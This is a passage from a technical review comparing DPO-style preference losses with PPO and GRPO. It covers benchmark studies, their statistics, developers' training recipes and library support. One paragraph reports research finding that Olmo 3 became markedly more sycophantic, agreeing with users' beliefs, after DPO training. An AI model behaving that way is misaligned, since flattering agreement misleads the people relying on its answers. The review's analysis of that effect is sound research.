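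Surveys don't yet share a classification either, so the same method can be grouped quite differently from one survey to the next. The survey by Liu and colleagues sorts methods by data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property, while the one by Xiao and colleagues sorts them by research question, such as the effect of the reference model or of different kinds of feedback.

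| Method | Survey by Liu and colleagues | Survey by Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairwise feedback | Implicit reward modelling |
| KTO | Single-answer feedback | Different kinds of feedback |
| β-DPO | Data quality | KL penalty and reference model |
| DPO with the likelihood term | Sentence-level preferences | Different kinds of feedback |

Liu and colleagues object that sorting by research question hides the connections between methods. Their own scheme has a similar weakness, since they put Cal-DPO under single-answer feedback even though it trains on pairs of answers.

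The survey by Liu and colleagues cites more than 70 papers under data strategy alone, and new methods are still appearing. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, September 2026) proposed DP3O, which trains an explicit preference model and then uses its probabilities to train the policy. Like NVIDIA's framework, DP3O replaces DPO's all-or-nothing labels with graded ones.

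## Do the variants beat DPO under equal conditions?

Most of the evidence for a variant comes from the paper that introduced it, where the people proposing the variant chose the model, data and benchmark and trained the DPO baseline. A badly tuned baseline makes a new method look better, and the ORPO, β-DPO and KTO papers all seem to contain one. Comparisons that train many methods on the same model and data should be more informative. They suggest that few variants, if any, reliably beat a well-tuned DPO, though some of them provide much weaker evidence than their size implies.

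In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) made an early comparison using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They split the worked solutions into steps and made each rejected step by replacing the digits of a correct one with random digits. Falcon2-11B solved 55.4% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning. They then tuned each preference method separately, and DPO raised the score to 58.9%, compared with 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. They report one score per method on 1,319 problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so DPO's lead over KTO is probably real, but its lead over IPO could be chance. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reported preliminary tests on writing Amazon reviews, in which IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO didn't consistently beat DPO either.

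### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses much more thoroughly. Six normally follow a separate fine-tuning stage, while ORPO and the related ASFT combine fine-tuning and preference training. To compare all eight under the same conditions, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO and ASFT a separate fine-tuning stage, dropped the fine-tuning term from their losses, and added a tunable β.

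ORPO did much better with a separate fine-tuning stage and only the preference term in its loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 14.8% in the original one-stage version to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Starting from a fine-tuned model but keeping the fine-tuning term gave 13.4%. Meng and colleagues used that last combination in the SimPO paper, which may be why ORPO did so badly there.

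In the main comparison, each model was fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset and then trained on UltraFeedback, with a search over β and the learning rate for every method. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 2 points either way.

| Loss compares the two answers | Win rate | Loss scores each answer separately | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
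| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA (noise contrastive alignment) | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

All four losses that compare answers scored higher than any of the four that evaluate each answer separately. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gives the largest gap, so a permutation test gives p = 1/70, or 0.014. The differences among the losses that compare answers are close to the margin of error. SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO may also be partly due to answer length, which Arena-Hard doesn't correct for.

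Unequal tuning doesn't explain the pattern. The paper's search ranges gave NCA 36 combinations of β and learning rate on this model, DPO 18 and SimPO 7. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings using the same benchmarks they report, which slightly overstates every method's score. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids this by choosing settings for DPO and PPO on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without using AlpacaEval scores.

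Cal-DPO belongs in this group even though its loss includes DPO's comparison of the two answers, because that comparison has little effect when β is very low. Cal-DPO did best with a β of 0.0003, even lower than the 0.001 in its own paper.

Gorbatovski and colleagues think that scoring answers separately wastes a model's capacity. Training can reduce this kind of loss by raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which does nothing to rank them. Such shifts don't change a loss that depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so the model's capacity goes into ranking. The researchers expect the waste to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because a model has more than enough capacity for easy tasks and can't learn the difficult rankings in very hard ones anyway.

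The results fit this reasonably well. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and APO-zero came first. On UltraFeedback the same model gave mixed results. With Mistral 7B the two groups separated again. However, "intermediate difficulty" is loosely defined, so it could be applied to whichever task shows a gap.

Cal-DPO and APO-zero control each answer's likelihood separately to stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. Their inventors valued this property, but it hurt both methods here. Preventing that fall in likelihood evidently isn't always worth the harm to ranking. The study gives little reason to prefer any one of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO over the others, which agrees with the near-tie that Ahrabian and colleagues found between DPO and SimPO.

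### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) compared direct losses with reinforcement learning. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with what they count as 17 algorithms, in more than 3,500 runs. For each algorithm, they tried three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one further setting.

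The reinforcement-learning methods included REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward, and a version that first subtracts the expected reward as a baseline. They also included GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. The table shows how often some of the trained models beat their fine-tuned starting model, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model.

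| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n training | 68% | 58% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n as consistently the best. But IPO was no better on dialogue than the model it started from, so it doesn't fit that description. Each figure comes from 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of a little over 3 points, so GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could be chance. DPO's leads of 11 and 10 points over PPO are more convincing.

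The judge is another source of uncertainty, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a method that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70% of comparisons, yet GRPO won 75%. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the judge may be more accurate when two answers differ clearly. But its mistakes may also favour the kind of answer that training against a reward model produces, in which case the table overstates the performance of some methods more than others.

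This study also used a different version of DPO from the one Rafailov and colleagues published. It collected new preferences during training, so the model learned from its own fresh answers. Its β seems to mean something different too, since the best value on two of the three tasks was 0, which would make the standard loss constant and teach the model nothing. DPO's high rank is therefore evidence for online DPO and doesn't show whether offline DPO beats IPO or KTO.

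### Twenty losses with five seeds each

The largest test limited to DPO-style losses is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each (100 runs in all). The preference pairs were the model's own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and Li measured accuracy on the test problems. The table shows half of the results.

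| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| cDPO | 50.72% | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.48% | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| APO | 48.07% | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.32 |
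| β-DPO | 45.75% | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by 19, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO's result met this threshold, and SimPO performed worse than DPO. Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

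The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

2.3 · √(2/5) ≈ 1.45 points

With so few runs, a gap must be about 4.3 standard errors, or roughly 6 points, to pass the corrected threshold. Almost no paper proposing a DPO variant has reported a gap that large on this kind of test. At this level of noise, the design's chance of detecting a 1-point gap is closer to 1% than to the 80% Li states.

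Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that the methods are equal. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. That lead is probably inflated because ORPO was the best of 19 candidates, but the data are equally compatible with a useful gain and a trivial one.

The standard deviations are hard to interpret. Li discovered after the main runs that the seed didn't control how PyTorch shuffled the training data, so runs with different seeds saw the same examples in the same order. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical to the last digit across all five seeds. Yet the accuracy of every loss in the table varies between seeds, even though Li generated the test answers with greedy decoding, which has no randomness. In an appendix, DPO scores exactly 51.18% on each of three seeds, which is hard to reconcile with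 its standard deviation of 2.27 in the main table. The preprint doesn't explain where the variation comes from, and if it doesn't come from training, the significance tests don't measure what they appear to.

Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO scored 52.5%, 52.2% and 52.0%, while DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. Every IPO run beat every DPO run, and IPO's average was 3.2 points higher. Three runs are too few for certainty, but these cleaner results suggest that IPO has a real advantage on this task, which contradicts the headline.

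The order of the table may not be all noise either. Plain fine-tuning on GSM8K's correct solutions scored 54.4% in the repaired runs, higher than any of the 20 losses. The two highest-scoring losses, ORPO and DPO-Positive, both help keep the correct solutions likely. ORPO includes a fine-tuning term, and DPO-Positive penalises any fall in the chosen answer's likelihood. This fits what Pang and colleagues found when they added a likelihood term to DPO for mathematics.

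### SimPO's settings and its recovery at 7 billion parameters

Li says that every loss ran at its published default settings, but SimPO did not. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, so γ was five times β. Meng and colleagues recommended a γ of about half of β. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches, SimPO did best with that ratio and a β between 0.5 and 2.

The ratio γ/β matters because it sets SimPO's target for the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities. At a ratio of 0.5, a typical token of the chosen answer has to be 1.6 times as probable as one of the rejected answer, and at Li's ratio of 5, 148 times as probable. Once the two averages differ by 2, the pair's gradient weight is down to 0.05 with a β of 2 and a γ of 1, but it is still 0.57 at Li's settings. Training at Li's settings therefore gives pairs the model already separates well almost as much weight as the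 rest, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the model changes. SimPO's last place is therefore poor evidence against SimPO as published.

Some of the other losses may also have run at unsuitable settings. Li lists Cal-DPO among the methods whose training went wrong, because its loss ended between 10 and 45. But that is an improvement on the loss of an untrained policy, which is 50.7 at a β of 0.1, the value listed for the main methods. β-DPO was unstable, as its published formula would suggest.

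Li also compared five methods on larger models. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last to first, at the same β and γ.

| Method (7 billion parameters) | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 76.4% | 80.3% |

The preprint calls this a complete reversal of the rankings. But SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is only about 1.4 standard errors on a test of this size, and the runs at this scale had the seed fault, so each method effectively had one run. The lead also depends on the scoring method. Strict scoring accepts a final answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring looks for a number anywhere in the text. Under flexible scoring, DPO comes first and SimPO barely beats fine-tuning. Perhaps the SimPO model gives the correct answer and then keeps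 writing, so flexible scoring picks up a later number.

Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest frozen, but trained all the parameters of the smaller models. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model both ways and got similar results, with SimPO scoring 6.90% both times. However, that model is a poor test case. Before any preference training, it scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, so the strict score mostly measured formatting.

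The most reliable finding from the larger models is that a ranking of methods at one size, on one task and under one scoring rule doesn't carry over to another. Li's results on other benchmarks support this. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods, one of them a form of GRPO, were 19 points apart on GSM8K but only half a point apart on competition mathematics.

### DPO against PPO and GRPO

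Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, rather than with other offline losses, and both favoured PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on all their tests, including competitive programming. They argued that DPO can favour answers unlike any in its training data, because nothing in the data penalises them. Ivison, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, with PPO ahead by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data helped more than switching algorithms, raising scores for instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

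Spangher and colleagues, by contrast, found that PPO trailed DPO by 10 points or more. The two findings are compatible because Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, training it on newly generated answers as PPO usually does and DPO usually doesn't. Their PPO may also have been poorly tuned, since they varied only three of its many settings. Xu and colleagues had credited much of PPO's success to details such as large batches and normalised advantages.

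GRPO has largely the same purpose as PPO but needs no value function. For a group of answers to one prompt with rewards r₁ to r_n, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes four solutions to a maths problem, and a program gives 1 to the correct one and 0 to the other three. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

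This helps to explain a difference Li observed between model sizes. With groups of four, GRPO scored 32.5% on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly below DPO's 34.0%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. Before training, the smaller model solved 20% of the test problems and the larger one 31%. If every problem were equally hard, all four attempts would fail 42% of the time for the smaller model and 22% for the larger one. In practice problems differ in difficulty, so more groups than this are wasted for both models, but the smaller model still gets fewer useful ones. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO, and Li didn't run GRPO on the models above that size.

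Li's GRPO had the advantage over DPO of learning from fresh answers and having a program check each one. Spangher and colleagues' results partly separate these two advantages, because their online DPO also had fresh answers and came close to GRPO, with 69% on both tasks against 75% and 68%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the fresh answers rather than the reinforcement-learning update. *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) supports this theoretically by treating GRPO as a way of contrasting good answers with bad ones. Li says GRPO's 9-point lead partly contradicts that paper, but Li's DPO learned from pairs collected before training, and similar updates can give very different results on different data.

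The choice of algorithm still matters within online training. Li tried two other forms of GRPO that calculate the loss over whole answers instead of individual tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, one scored 39.6% and the other 5.2%, well below the untrained model. These gaps are much larger than those between most offline losses, although the 5.2% score seems more likely to reflect a fault in the settings or code than the method's actual performance.

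### The case for the variants

Defenders of the variants can fairly object that a comparison without tuning mostly measures the hyperparameter settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only β and the learning rate. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons. DPO's total gain over supervised fine-tuning was 176 points, a 73% win rate, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

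The best settings also varied with model size and dataset, and the loss on held-out pairs predicted them poorly. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4e-7, but on a mixture of tests in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge it did best with a rate five times higher. Comparing 20 losses at a single setting, as Li's study did, could therefore rank them in almost any order. DPO is as sensitive to these settings as its rivals, so many of the gains reported in papers that introduced variants may come from a DPO baseline trained at the wrong learning rate.

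SimPO is especially easy to tune badly because its two settings, β and γ, interact. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses this problem and replaces both with a single number taken from the distribution of reward gaps in the data. A method that works only after a careful search is at a disadvantage, but Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO gave good results at more of its settings than DPO did.

Comparisons on the smallest models are also less reliable. When Mahadik and colleagues had two judges rank nine settings on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the rankings had a correlation of −0.27. For models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the correlation was at least 0.90. The smallest models' answers may be too alike in quality to rank, and if so, experiments on them can't show which loss is best. The comparisons in this section stop at 14 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest models developers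 train.

The defenders' best argument is that Li's data had few of the faults that many variants were designed to address, such as wrong labels, a bias towards length, or feedback that doesn't come in pairs. Li's pairs came from maths problems whose answers a program can check, so methods built to resist wrong labels had little to correct. KTO's main strength, learning from unpaired feedback, gives it no advantage when every method receives complete pairs. If the variants work as intended, a tie on clean data is the expected result, and it leaves open how they compare on data with the faults they target.

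This defence works well against Li's study but less well against Gorbatovski and colleagues'. They tuned every method, used general chat data with a known length bias, and still found little difference between DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The defence also doesn't support the claim, made in several of the original papers, that a variant is better in general. For a developer with limited time, changing the data may help more than changing the loss. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed and selected pairs from public datasets by reward and quality. The resulting mixture beat larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks.

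### A parallel with image generation

Li compares the variants of DPO to those of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. After the first GAN in 2014, researchers proposed many alternative losses and reported improvements for most of them. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested several in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018) and found that none consistently outperformed the others. With enough tuning and random restarts, most variants reached similar scores.

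The parallel fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' results better than Li's own, because Lucic and colleagues searched widely for each method's best settings before comparing them. They compared the best results each loss could reach, and most DPO-style losses that compare two answers do seem to reach about the same level. Some may still be easier to tune than others. A developer who can afford only a few training runs may reasonably choose the loss that works well across the widest range of settings, even if its best result is no better than DPO's.

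## What model developers adopted

Developers of open models have mostly used DPO in its original form or with a small change, such as length normalisation or an added likelihood term. Their technical reports are the best evidence of which methods proved useful outside research papers, but they are incomplete. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) noted that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data by November 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their flagship models, so those models aren't evidence for or against any of these methods. Developers also tend to leave out their failures, and Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that published reports "only show what worked".

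### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after the DPO paper, but still trained it with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The early versions learned only from the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and Meta added PPO for the final version.

Two smaller teams soon tried DPO instead. Hugging Face trained Zephyr (October 2023) and the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 2 (November 2023) with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. Tülu 2 showed that this worked at 70 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues describe such pipelines as simpler and cheaper than those of the large companies, but say the models lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions.

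Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose main report appeared in July 2024. Meta found that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and did better, especially at following instructions. In each of six training rounds, Meta sampled answers, fine-tuned on those a reward model scored highest, and then ran DPO on recent preference pairs.

Meta changed the DPO loss by adding the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had used for reasoning, with a weight of 0.2, and by excluding formatting tokens such as the marker that ends an answer. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO trains the model to make the same token more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta thought this conflict was making the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

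### Tülu 3 and the choice of loss

Tülu 3, released in November 2024, comes with the most detailed public account of how a developer chose among these methods. Lambert and colleagues started from an early fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, trained it on UltraFeedback with each of several algorithms, and averaged each version's scores across their benchmarks.

| Method | Runs | Lowest average | Highest average |
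|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

They chose length-normalised DPO because it was the only method that improved on the starting model. But they tried it six times and ordinary DPO only once. The best length-normalised run made one pass through the data, while the ordinary DPO run made three. With three passes and otherwise identical settings, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, below ordinary DPO. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the chosen settings than for the loss.

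The choice of preference data and learning rate mattered at least as much. Replacing UltraFeedback with the developers' own mixture of preference data added 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. On the final mixture, lowering the larger model's learning rate from 5e-7 to 2e-7 raised its average score from 71.1 to 74.4.

The mixture contained about 271,000 pairs for the smaller model and 334,000 for the larger one. GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt, some of which came from the model being trained. Adding new prompts helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts didn't. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs this way left the average score about the same.

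Lambert and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because it required less computation. In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one for DPO, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they acknowledge that more work might have improved PPO.

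They also saved memory by calculating the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, which weakens one argument for SimPO and ORPO.

### Rewards from a checker

After DPO, Tülu 3 has a further stage that Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer:

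maximise E( v(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here v is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. For an instruction with a constraint, it tests whether the answer meets the constraint. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half maths problems and half instructions. The final 8-billion-parameter model used a β of 0.05, so a correct answer with a log-ratio of 20 would lose only 1 of its 10 points.

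Scores for the 405-billion-parameter version show what each stage contributed.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

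DPO produced nearly all of the gain in chat but lowered the competition mathematics score by 3.5 points. RLVR then raised that score by 7.4 points, which was possible because a program can check a maths answer. No program can reliably decide which of two essays is better.

A checker doesn't remove every problem with rewards. When Lambert and colleagues lowered the KL penalty, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's result also made performance worse. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 65 hours with reinforcement learning, compared with 10 hours with DPO on the same number of GPUs.

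### The move to GRPO

Tülu 3 used PPO for this stage and still needed a reward model, because PPO's value function worked best when initialized from a general reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that switching to GRPO, which has no value function, removed the need for a reward model when training the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. That run sampled 16 answers per prompt.

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, but the method got most of its attention after January 2025, when the company used it to train its reasoning model R1. Checkable rewards suited the new interest in mathematics, programming and tool use, where a model may write thousands of tokens before reaching an answer. Offline preference pairs are less useful here because the model has to find solutions that may not be in any dataset.

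DPO remained useful as the stage before reinforcement learning. In the Tülu 3 experiments, a model that started RLVR after supervised fine-tuning alone eventually reached the same training reward as one that had also been through DPO, but it moved further from its starting point. Starting from a stronger model also usually led to better results on test problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), on the Allen Institute's next models, reports that a model trained with DPO is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than one trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

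### Delta learning and its side effects

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute kept the order of fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR but changed the preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the chosen answer in 125,000 delta-learning pairs comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 cover longer conversations.

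The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled its rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user believes, after DPO. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The increase persisted through RLVR, which isn't surprising, since a program that marks maths answers doesn't reward a model for disagreeing with its user.

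AMD's developers used Olmo 3's preference data to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO at first made the model less accurate than it had been after fine-tuning, although the same recipe had not caused this problem in an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved helpfulness without harming reasoning.

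Hugging Face aligned SmolLM3, its 3-billion-parameter model, with APO after supervised fine-tuning, according to its *SmolLM3 3B*. This is a rare case of a developer choosing one of the less common losses.

### NVIDIA's changing recipe

NVIDIA changed its training recipe quickly. Its researchers proposed a general framework for DPO-style losses in 2025, but the company's Nemotron 3 Nano, released that December, had no offline preference training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by RLVR with GRPO, RLHF, and more RLVR.

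The RLHF stage still uses comparisons. NVIDIA trained a large Qwen3 model to reason about two answers, give each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and rank them. For each prompt, NVIDIA arranged 16 answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 judgements instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

The model's reasoning then grew longer, although the judge was given only the final answers. NVIDIA therefore added a length adjustment to the reward. If three answers took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, their adjustments would be +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A similar adjustment applied to the length of the final answers, and the best answers could earn an extra bonus for being short. Together these changes cut length by 30% without reducing accuracy. R-DPO penalizes every token equally, but NVIDIA's adjustment depends only on how an answer's length compares with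 that of other answers to the same prompt, so the model isn't penalized when a hard question needs a long answer.

NVIDIA tested DPO on Nemotron 3 Nano to stop the model from calling tools it didn't have. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems, and NVIDIA used them to build preference pairs that ranked correct answers without such calls higher. Training lasted 50 steps and included a likelihood term with a weight of 0.2, as in Llama 3.

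| | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO | False tool calls before | False tool calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 80.9% | 84.6% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 65.2% | 69.2% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

The drop in false tool calls on GPQA is the most convincing result, but NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance. DPO's low cost matters less to a developer who plans to run large-scale reinforcement learning anyway.

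The training stages changed again in later Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places RLHF last, after RLVR and a separate stage for software engineering. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which describes a model that also handles images, audio and video, reintroduces DPO and places it before reinforcement learning. It combines DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which, like KTO, learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

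*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a final stage of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that several specialised models give to each token. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps this stage for Super, after running RLHF and RLVR together, and uses GRPO to train teachers for agent tasks and reasoning. The smaller Lightning model gets only fine-tuning and RLVR.

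### Which tasks go to DPO

Recipes divide the work between DPO and GRPO in different ways. Tülu 3 closely fits the common explanation for DPO's survival, that DPO handles tasks without a checkable answer and GRPO handles the rest. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, however, the DPO labels depend on whether an answer about an image is correct. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, described in a December 2024 report, nearly reversed the roles. It used DPO on pairs selected by running code and checking answers, then GRPO with a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness.

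Cost and convenience explain more of developers' choices. DPO can train on existing answers from any model, and a training run is short. The table lists the main recipes by the date of the report or release.

| Model | Date | Preference method | Place in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | After fine-tuning |
| Zephyr | Oct 2023 | DPO | After fine-tuning |
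| Tülu 2 | Nov 2023 | DPO | After fine-tuning |
| Llama 3 | Jul 2024 | DPO with a likelihood term | End of each of six rounds |
| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | Length-normalised DPO | Between fine-tuning and RLVR |
| Qwen2.5 | Dec 2024 | DPO, then GRPO with a reward model | After fine-tuning |
| OLMo 2 | Jan 2025 | DPO | Between fine-tuning and RLVR |
| SmolLM3 | Jul 2025 | APO | After fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 | Dec 2025 | DPO with delta learning | Between fine-tuning and RLVR |
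| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | RLHF with a reasoning judge | Between two stages of RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Apr 2026 | RLHF | After RLVR |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Apr 2026 | DPO with BCO | Before reinforcement learning |
| Instella-MoE | Sep 2026 | DPO with delta learning | After fine-tuning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Oct 2026 | RLHF, together with RLVR | Before distillation |

### What the software supports

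Many developers don't write their own training code, so the methods that libraries maintain affect what they use. Hugging Face's TRL is the most downloaded library, at about 3 million a month. In *TRL v1.0* (2026), published on 31 March, Hugging Face counts more than 75 methods in the library but promises stability for only a few: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO, along with close variants.

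Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation for version 0.24.0, from October 2025, listed ORPO, CPO, BCO, KTO and PPO alongside DPO. By December, Hugging Face had moved ORPO, PPO and online DPO to an experimental module, where the code can change without notice, according to its *Releases* page. The table compares the documentation for version 0.24.0 with that from June and August 2026.

| Method | Version 0.24.0 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
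|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Main list | Stable | Stable |
| GRPO, RLOO | Main list | Stable | Stable |
| KTO | Main list | Experimental | Stable |
| ORPO, CPO, BCO | Main list | Experimental | Experimental |
| PPO | Main list | Experimental | Experimental |

KTO's return makes sense because it can train on ratings of single responses, which DPO can't. Distillation has also become more common, and by August the page for version 1.11.0 listed a distillation trainer as stable.

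These labels reflect demand more than quality, because Hugging Face promotes a method when enough people use it to justify maintaining it. The list also omits some variants that are settings within another method's trainer, such as IPO in the DPO trainer and SimPO in the CPO trainer.

Other libraries offer even less choice. Hugging Face compared nine, including its own, TRL. Two supported DPO but no other preference loss, three supported none, and one provided only basic building blocks for users to assemble. Only TRL, OAT and LLaMA-Factory offered several, and LLaMA-Factory did so through TRL.

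### The variants of GRPO

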